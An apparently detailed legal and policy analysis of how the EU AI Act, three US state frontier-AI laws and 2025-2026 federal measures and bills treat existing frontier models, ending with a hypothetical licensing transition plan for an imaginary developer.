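The EU AI Act has an explicit transition rule for existing models, though it does not license them. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must document their "general-purpose" models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

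The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025. Under *Article 111*, providers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, evaluate models, have them recalled, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the rule protects existing models from fines for only one year longer than new ones. The extra time may have mattered more for private lawsuits, which *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, described as an immediate risk for newer models.

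Models still in training on August 2, 2025, got no extra time, because they were not yet on the market. The Commission expected providers to report, within two weeks, any of these models that posed systemic risk. It also asked providers that foresaw difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It promised "particular consideration" to providers that had not yet released a systemic-risk model, an unusual case of a regulator treating newcomers more leniently.

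The Commission does not require developers to retrain models already on the market, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data no longer exists, or where recovering it would be disproportionately hard. Developers must disclose and justify any such case. A licensing agency could treat missing training records the same way.

### The dispute over modified models

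Article 111 does not address exempt models that are modified after the cutoff. Shortly before the Commission published its guidelines, Simmons & Simmons argued that every later version of an exempt model should be exempt too. The firm said it would be "farcical" for a small adjustment to trigger duties that did not yet apply to the original. It also pointed out that a company adapting another developer's model could not document it properly if that developer had not yet had to document anything.

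The Commission's answer depends on who changes the model. If the original provider does, it remains the same model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities and includes all the provider's later work on it, before and after release. The transition rule covers that whole lifecycle.

If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third as much computation as went into the original. The new provider must document only its own changes, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original posed systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider in this way as exceptional, so most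 companies that adapt a model will have no duties as its provider.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reads the guidelines to mean that a provider's own later work never creates a new model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) is more cautious, advising both providers and other companies to consider carefully whether their work continues the original model or creates a new one. Orrick's reading fits the wording better, but the caution is understandable because the guidelines do not bind the courts.

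The Commission's approach favors incumbents. A developer with a model on the market in July 2025 could keep improving it for two years without the new duties, while a competitor that released a similar model that September had to comply from the start. This advantage is limited because the exemption ends on the same date for every version of the older model.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this deadline. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on July 27. They added a short transition period for systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers of systems on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to meet the Act's requirement to mark such output as artificial.

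The amendments also changed the treatment of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Existing systems are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, and the exemption has no end date unless the system is meant for use by public authorities. This is close to the rule for coal boilers. The cutoff had been August 2, 2026, but Article 111 now ties it to the date the high-risk rules start to apply, which the amendments moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Postponing the rules also gave companies more time to put systems on the market that will count as existing.

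### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training by the developer. They put most duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that figure, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting itself up.

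| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Large developers need a published safety framework | From the start | From the start | From January 1, 2028 |
| Large developers must file a statement before operating | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
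| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect in January, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

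None of the laws exempts existing companies. California's covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, which includes training done before the law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from both its old and new models. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

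The laws do distinguish between new and existing models when they require reports on individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A model that was already deployed when the law took effect needs no report unless the developer substantially modifies it. This exemption works as a grandfather clause, although the laws do not use that term, and it has no end date. It should matter less each year as developers replace their models.

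The laws let developers decide what counts as a substantial modification. A large developer must describe in its framework how it makes that decision, and it can face penalties for not following the framework. This lets the test change with the technology, but a developer could choose one that few updates would meet. California also requires transparency reports from smaller frontier developers, which do not have to publish a framework, but gives them no test for what counts as substantial.

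New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come closest to licensing the company. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state unless it has a current statement on file naming its owners and contacts. Because the rule covers operating a model, it applies to existing developers from the first day, even if they release nothing new. Both laws only require registration, however. The Illinois law gives the state no grounds for refusing a complete statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

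Illinois law is less clear about when transparency reports must begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives January 1, 2028, but the provision on these reports has no start date, so the law's general date of January 1, 2027, seems to apply. However, a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under its framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. Requiring basic reports in 2027 and full ones from 2028 would be a sensible compromise, but the law does not explicitly provide for it.

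These laws will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later ones will be well behind the frontier. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

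### Published weights

When a developer has published a model's weights, the existing operation includes every downloaded copy. A regulator could find the official download page and the large cloud companies that run the model for customers, but not most of the private copies. The Commission's power to have a model recalled would be effective against a chatbot, because the developer can switch it off, but recalling published weights would remove the official download and leave the downloaded copies in use.

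Requiring a license to possess the weights would make thousands of users incumbents. A general license could cover them, but the regulator would learn little from it. The regulator would do better to concentrate on cloud companies, which it can identify and inspect.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a published model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines are unclear on whether to add the computation together when several companies modify the same model in turn, each staying below the threshold. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties,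 unless the model poses systemic risk.

In the three states, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. This definition seems to exclude a small company that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little more. It is less clear whether the original developer must report an incident involving the small company's version, since the duty covers incidents with "its" frontier models. Under an amendment in the Illinois General Assembly, someone who trained a model would not have been the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated person, but the final law omits this.

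Published weights also make a transition period risky. A developer that expected the regulator to refuse permission could publish the weights before the deadline, and no later decision could undo that. A legislature that wants to control the publication of weights should therefore apply the requirement as soon as the law passes, even if it gives developers more time for everything else.

### One model, released twice

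Suppose a large developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and released it in Europe and California in June 2025. In October 2026 it trained the model with another 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the original amount, and released the result as version 2.

Under the Commission's guidelines, version 2 is the same model, so the developer has until August 2, 2027, to document it, publish the training summary and meet the systemic-risk duties. This holds regardless of the new version number or the amount of extra training, as long as the training builds on the original pre-training run. But if another company had added 7 × 10²⁵ operations, just over a third of the original amount, it would probably have become the provider of a new systemic-risk model and had to comply at once.

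The guidelines treat a new large pre-training run as the start of a new model, but they do not say how to classify a second run that is nearly as big as the first and starts from the old weights. They also do not settle whether distillation, in which a developer trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate the first, creates a new model. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, but then adopt a broad definition of a model that leaves the question open. A court could also reject the Commission's reading and hold that a much improved version 2 first came on the market in 2026.

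The extra time covers only the duties for models. If the developer offers version 2 through a chatbot, the separate rule on marking artificial output applies to the chatbot. That rule gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot that switched to version 2 in October still counted as already on the market.

In California, the developer owed no transparency report in June 2025 because the law was not yet in force. The model came under the developer's safety framework on January 1, 2026. Version 2 needed a report by the day of its release if it was a new or substantially modified model, and the developer would have used its own framework to decide whether it was. If the framework defines a substantial modification by changes in dangerous capabilities, and tests found none, the developer could reasonably have published nothing. If the definition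 covers any increase in computation above 10 percent, the developer owed a report.

The answer would be clearer if the original had used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. Another 3 × 10²⁵ would have brought the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, making version 2 the developer's first release of that model as a frontier model. Version 2 would then most naturally count as new and need a report, regardless of the framework's rules on modifications. In Europe, the smaller model would still have been well above 10²⁵ operations, and its developer would still have had until August 2027.

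## How American measures of 2025 and 2026 treat existing AI developers

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no licensing law for frontier models, but the federal government was already influencing when developers could release them. It used an executive order, export controls and requests to companies, and gave existing developers little or no time to adjust. Several bills would write federal oversight into law, and most would give those developers much more time.

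### Control without a licensing statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and then to design a voluntary framework for unreleased models. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether its model was capable enough to qualify, give the government up to thirty days' access before release, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The order did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

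On June 12 the Commerce Department went further and applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic was already supplying to customers, though it had announced Fable 5 only three days earlier. The department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Reddy reports that Anthropic could not reliably do this, so it withdrew them from everyone. A small group of approved cyber defenders later regained access to Mythos, on terms much like those of a temporary license. By November 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the controls were no longer keeping the Fable line off the market.

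The next developer affected was OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

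*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, about four weeks, to hire outside safety auditors. The Radio Act gave incumbents sixty days before penalties began, and they only had to send in an application.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, although no single step creates one. In its view, the president now determines what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, all without explicit authority from Congress. Reddy gives two reasons why a voluntary framework might not stay voluntary. Early access is valuable to customers, so a developer gains by helping to choose who gets it. The test is also classified,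 so a developer can learn whether its model qualifies only by approaching the government.

The administration says the framework is voluntary, as the order provides, and the facts partly support this. OpenAI agreed to a request that it could have refused without violating the order. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew its models from Americans too because it could not separate the two groups. GPT-5.6 could lawfully have launched without permission, so strictly speaking it did not need a license.

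But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. Reddy thinks a developer is unlikely to decline to take part after that. This seems right, though the summer's evidence is limited to one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing approval before release as the administration's current approach.

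The more serious objection concerns discretion. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but it cites the administration's long fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has labeled a supply chain risk, as a reason for distrust.

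The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Federal Radio Commission also had very broad discretion in 1927, but it published its orders and held hearings, so a station at least knew what it had to contest.

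### Five bills and their status

None of the following bills had become law by December 5, 2026:

- **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** Senator Josh Hawley introduced this bill on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would make developers take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy.
- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since revised it. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version.
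- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
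- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** In a summary of their proposal, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call for a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, so the terms below may well change. The dates for the FRONTIER Act come from the July text.

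| Bill | Models already released | Training runs in progress | When the main duties begin | What applies before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Developer must join the program to keep offering them | May continue, but the government can demand the data and weights | On enactment | Nothing; the program may start up to 90 days after the ban |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | May stay on sale; a safety framework must cover them | May continue; large developers must file a statement | After one year, and later for outside verification | Reports on new or modified models; emergency orders |
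| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency orders could stop them | May continue, subject to later limits on pace | Mostly after 18 months | Emergency orders; state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Apparently need no approval, since it comes before release | Apparently may finish, but the result needs approval | When a developer wants to release a model | State laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Banned if they count as superintelligence | Must stop if they count as advanced AI development | At once | The pause itself |

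### Models already on sale

Most of the bills would leave released models on the market. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) comes closest to requiring a license for them. Nobody could "deploy" an advanced system without taking part in the bill's testing program, and deploying includes selling or otherwise providing access to it, so a company that kept its chatbot running would probably be deploying it every day. But the bill in effect combines registration with inspection, because it sets no pass mark. A developer would have to submit to tests and hand over its code, training data or weights on request, and could then go on selling a model that had done badly.

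The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that assesses whether their safety measures are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies are in the top tier.

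An existing model would need no report of its own unless the developer substantially modified it. The state laws have the same kind of grandfather clause, but the July text defines a substantial modification differently, as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. Adding a feature or publishing the weights could count. Further training is not among the examples, so a developer could retrain an old model, offer it in the same way and argue that it owed no report. The regulator might answer that the retrained model was a new one. The regulator would have 180 days to write criteria for modifications, and until then developers would have to judge for themselves.

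The superintelligence ban is much harsher. It would cover any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might meet that test. The bill does not appear to exempt them, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a lawful product would raise constitutional questions about compensation that the other bills mostly avoid.

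### Training runs in progress

Only the superintelligence bill would clearly stop a training run that had already begun. The FRONTIER Act covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a developer halfway through its first run would count as an existing developer and could finish the run without permission. But starting a year after the law passed, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty would be $10,000 a day, which is ten times the figure in Illinois but only $3.65 million a year.

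If approval under the MONITOR Act comes only at release, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer could finish an expensive training run and then fail to get permission to sell the model. Reactor builders after 1954 faced less of this risk because they needed a construction permit before they spent most of the money. But a permit to train a model would have to depend on the developer's plans and safeguards, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

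The SAFE AI Act could affect training more directly. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computation could apply to a training run that was lawful when it started, so the treatment of unfinished runs would matter a great deal.

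### Starting dates

The Risk Evaluation Act appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its ban has no separate start date, so it would apply from enactment, but the Energy Department would have ninety days to set up the program that developers must join. On a literal reading, each developer selling an advanced model before the program existed could owe at least $1 million a day, or $90 million by the end of the ninety days. A court would probably reject that reading. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same problem with accelerator-produced materials in 2005, but it could suspend the requirement, a power the bill would not give the Energy Department.

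The FRONTIER Act staggers its deadlines more carefully. The regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and developers that are already large would have a year to publish a framework, hire an auditor and file their disclosure statements. A developer that became large later would have only 90 days, which is defensible because the rules would already exist by then.

Outside verification would have no fixed start date. Very large developers would have to hire a verification organization within a year after the regulator first licensed one that had room for a client. If the regulator were slow, or no suitable organization applied, the companies with the most advanced models could go without outside verification indefinitely. Congress also set no date for over-the-counter brokers in 1934, but the SEC could choose one. Here the date would depend partly on whether qualified organizations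 applied.

Suppose all three bills became law on April 1, 2027. The Energy Department's testing program would be due by June 30, 2027. The FRONTIER Act's rules would be due on September 28, 2027, and its framework, audit and filing duties would begin on April 1, 2028. If the regulator licensed a verification organization the day its rules came out, the largest developers would have until September 28, 2028, to hire one. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect on about October 1, 2028. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts would thus introduce their most demanding checks at almost the same time, even though Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the current bills and FRONTIER the least prescriptive.

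By the time most of the SAFE AI Act applied, a developer that kept each model on sale for eighteen months would have retired every model it was selling when the law passed.

### What applies in the meantime

The SAFE AI Act would partly cover this gap with emergency orders, which the Commerce Secretary could issue almost immediately. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would grant a similar power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

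These limits would address much of the complaint about discretion. The July bill would also have made such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the government could still have tried to justify export controls on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, so the bill might not have prevented a repeat of what happened in June.

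But an emergency power is a poor substitute for routine oversight. The Secretary must know that a model is dangerous before issuing an order, and until the testing and reporting duties begin, the government would depend on what developers chose to tell it. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem somewhat by giving the regulator only 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, half the time it gives developers to publish a framework.

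State laws would also apply in the meantime, unless Congress overrode them. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents, and its sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The summary gives no later start date for this provision. If it had taken effect at once, existing developers would have been free of some state duties for up to a year before federal ones replaced them.

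Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act do not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. That removes the gap, but large developers would have to follow both state and federal rules once the federal duties began.

### The closest historical devices

| Measure | Closest earlier device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls | The Atomic Energy Commission's power to take back reactor fuel at once | The Commission owned the fuel and had licensed its user |
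| GPT-5.6 preview | Radio's temporary permits of 1927 | The radio permits rested on a statute and published orders |
| Auditor deadline | The SEC's reliance on exchanges to police their members | Each developer hires its own auditor |
| Risk Evaluation Act | The 2005 law on accelerator-produced materials | The nuclear regulator could suspend the law until it had rules |
| FRONTIER Act | The staged dates of the 1934 Act | The last stage waits for a private verifier |
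| SAFE AI Act | The 1992 transfer of the uranium enrichment plants | The plants kept their old safety overseer until the new one was ready |
| MONITOR Act | Operating licenses for reactors after 1954 | The reactors were nearly all new |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The Radio Act's refusal to protect half-built stations | Finished stations stayed on the air |

The pause has the weakest precedent. None of the three older statutes made a whole industry stop work until a regulator was ready. The pause would also reverse the usual incentives, because delay by the agency would hurt incumbents instead of helping them. Developers would probably lobby for the new agency to open quickly, and perhaps to adopt easy rules. The summary sets no deadline for the agency, and opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking its budget or the confirmation of its head.

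### Why the sponsors chose different speeds

The Risk Evaluation Act's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence before it decides on permanent rules. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is reasonable when nobody knows what a license should test for. The Federal Radio Commission also used its first short licenses to find out which stations were worth keeping.

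The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to move quickly without slowing the industry. Representative Jay Obernolte told Ripon Advance that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and Representative Scott Peters warned in a release from Obernolte's office that time to get AI policy right was running out. They had already changed their approach once that summer. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years and required large developers to have risk plans before releasing new models.

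*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI models. His request followed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. On September 16 Trahan and Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Schiff made a similar case in the Senate. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

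The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also stress urgency. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer said Congress should act quickly but also "get it right". Jacobs described the emergency power as a targeted way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues support the bill but consider time its biggest problem, calling eighteen months "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI.

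Some of that wait is justified. The government would have to hire evaluators who can test frontier models, give them secure access to company systems and write safety standards that do not yet exist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed Congress's eighteen-month deadline for its accelerator rules, although the hazards were familiar. Standards written in a hurry could also ban harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

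There seems to be little reason for most of the duties to wait for the one that takes longest to meet. The SEC registered two dozen exchanges within about four months of the 1934 Act by relying mainly on documents, and there are fewer frontier developers than that. The biggest companies should also have most of the paperwork already, because California requires safety frameworks, so the FRONTIER Act's one-year deadline for its own framework looks generous.

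## A transition plan for developers already training frontier models

Most of the bills of 2025 and 2026 contain little about how a developer already in operation would get from its first filing to a final licensing decision. The hypothetical statute below illustrates how the older devices might fit together and where they would run into difficulty. It is not a recommendation. It covers any company that has trained, or is training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the three state laws.

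An imaginary developer, Tamarack, has three things on the day the law passes (day 0):

- Model A, which customers have been using for eight months.
- Model B, a stronger model that only Tamarack's engineers and automated research jobs use. Training it took 8 × 10²⁶ operations.
- Run C, which will take 120 days, 2 × 10²⁷ operations and $5 million a day. After 72 days it is 60 percent complete, and Tamarack has spent $360 million on it.

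### The sequence

The license covers the company, but the regulator decides separately on each model and training run. Nobody pays penalties for lacking a license until day 60, the same relief that Congress gave broadcasters in 1927.

| Step | What the developer files | What the regulator does | What happens on default | Device it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, by day 30 | Owners, data centers, and every model and run above the threshold | Publishes the list of companies and checks it against cloud companies' records | Daily penalty of twice the run's computing cost; cloud companies must cut off the run on day 60 | The 1934 ban, which covered brokers as well as exchanges |
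| Temporary license, by day 60 | Consent to inspection and a narrow waiver of prior rights | Licenses everyone whose filing is complete, and sends inspectors | Training stops at once and sales stop 30 days later | Radio's temporary permits |
| Interim limits, from day 0 | A weekly log of computation and internal use | Compares the logs with electricity use and computing bills | Suspension after two days' notice | The maximum power in those permits |
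| Review, from day 60 to month 18 | Test results, security plan and incident history | Decides on the riskiest models by day 180 and the rest by month 18 | Missing evidence counts against the developer; a late regulator gets one extension of 60 days | The 1928 order that made 164 stations justify themselves |
| Decision | A plan to fix any shortcomings | Grants a full license, approves a compliance plan or refuses | Missed dates bring tighter limits, then refusal | The compliance plans for the uranium enrichment plants |

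From day 0, before any of these steps is complete, nobody may publish the weights of a model above the threshold without permission, because no later decision could recall them.

### Registration and the temporary license

Tamarack registers on day 20 and has to list Model B, although no customer has ever used it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined American and European rules from 2025 and found their scope ambiguous enough for models used only inside a company to escape oversight. The hypothetical law avoids this by counting every model above the threshold, whoever uses it. Tamarack also files a digital fingerprint of each model and of run C's latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

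The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10,000 a day would be 0.2% of what run C costs. A penalty of twice the computing cost would be harder to ignore, and the duty on cloud companies works even if the developer refuses to pay. That duty does not work on a developer that owns its chips, so the regulator would also need a quick way to get a court order.

In the waiver, Tamarack agrees only that training or selling a model before the law took effect gives it no right to a license. It keeps its constitutional objections, including any claim to compensation, as the stock exchanges did in 1934. Such a narrow waiver mainly keeps Tamarack from arguing about its status during the review.

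Consent to inspection matters more. Inspectors arrive on day 31 and work on Tamarack's own computers, so the weights never leave the building. They check the fingerprints, read the computing logs and find out who can copy the weights. If Tamarack thinks an inspection goes too far, it can ask a judge to rule within a few days.

### Limits, review and decision

Under the interim limits, no company may train a model with more computation than the largest run it had finished or begun by the day a congressional committee published the bill, 60 days before enactment. Tamarack began run C twelve days before that cutoff and can show what it planned, so its ceiling is 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Tamarack also may not increase its internal use of Model B beyond the level at registration. If it was running 3,000 automated research jobs at a time, it may keep running 3,000.

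A limit on computation is fairly easy to check, but it slows progress without stopping it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for licensing these models, noted that developers can also reach the frontier through better data and new algorithms. Congress has considered a cruder limit, a ban on building new AI data centers, which is described in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Inspectors could check for construction from outside a site, but Tamarack could go on training with the chips it already has.

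The regulator reviews Model B and run C before Model A because they are the most capable. The statute has to set this order, because an agency under pressure will tend to decide the easy applications first, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes. If Tamarack has lost some training records for Model A, the regulator accepts tests of the finished model instead.

Suppose Model B passes its safety tests, but 90 employees can copy its weights. The regulator approves a compliance plan that gives Tamarack 60 days to cut that number to ten and bars it from expanding internal use until then. Model A gets a full license in month 10. If the regulator had refused that license, customers would have had 60 days to move to another product. Tamarack would have kept the weights in secure storage and could then have added safeguards and applied again.

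### Three rules for the unfinished run

The hardest question on day 0 is what to do about run C. The law could let Tamarack finish it without conditions, let Tamarack finish it but require it to hold the model back until the regulator decides, or require Tamarack to stop.

| | Finish freely | Finish but hold | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Day 48 | Day 48 | Day 228, if the regulator approves on day 180 |
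| Earliest release | About day 62, after two weeks of Tamarack's own tests | When the regulator approves, by day 180 if it is on time | After day 228 and a second review |
| What Tamarack has in the meantime | The finished model | The finished model | A checkpoint at 60 percent |
| Cost of idle chips | None | None | Up to $900 million |

Letting Tamarack finish training freely is the simplest rule and gives the company the least to sue over. But the new model could be on sale for almost four months before the regulator had to decide on it. Customers would already be using the company's most capable model when the review began, and withdrawing it would be much harder than delaying its release.

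Holding the model avoids that, provided the rule also bars Tamarack from using the finished model for its own research while it waits. Theft is another danger. Smith points out that rules covering only deployment would not help if a foreign country stole a model from a poorly secured computing cluster during training. The temporary license would therefore need security conditions from its first day.

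Stopping run C does not destroy Tamarack's work, because the company can resume training from the checkpoint. But the run had already used 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations by day 0, 50% more than Model B needed in total. With a little further training, the checkpoint might be Tamarack's strongest model, so a stop order would have to forbid using it. The regulator would also have to decide twice, first on the checkpoint and Tamarack's plans, then on the finished model.

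If the chips sat idle for 180 days, the delay would cost more than the whole $600 million run. The real loss would probably be smaller, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply and Tamarack could use its chips to serve customers or rent them out. Tamarack's figures are modest for the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day.

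Advocates of stopping training runs can cite the developers' own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology got beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. These promises depend on evidence of danger, so they are a better argument for stopping a run that has failed a test than for stopping every run on day 0.

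For a run as far along as C, holding seems the best of the three rules, provided inspectors can test checkpoints and stop the run if they find something dangerous. There is a stronger case for stopping a run that is 5 percent complete, because Tamarack would have spent only $30 million and the regulator wouldn't have to deal with a finished model. A law could apply different rules at different stages, though developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their progress.

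### How far models could advance in the meantime

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the expected rise over d days is 14 × d ÷ 365. The table compares this expected rise with what happened in periods of the same length. Each count covers models that set a new record.

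| Period | Expected rise | Actual rise | New record holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, from January 1, 2026 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points | 1 |
| 180 days, from January 1, 2026 | 6.9 points | 7.4 points | 4 |
| 18 months, from January 1, 2025 | 21 points | 19.8 points | 11 |

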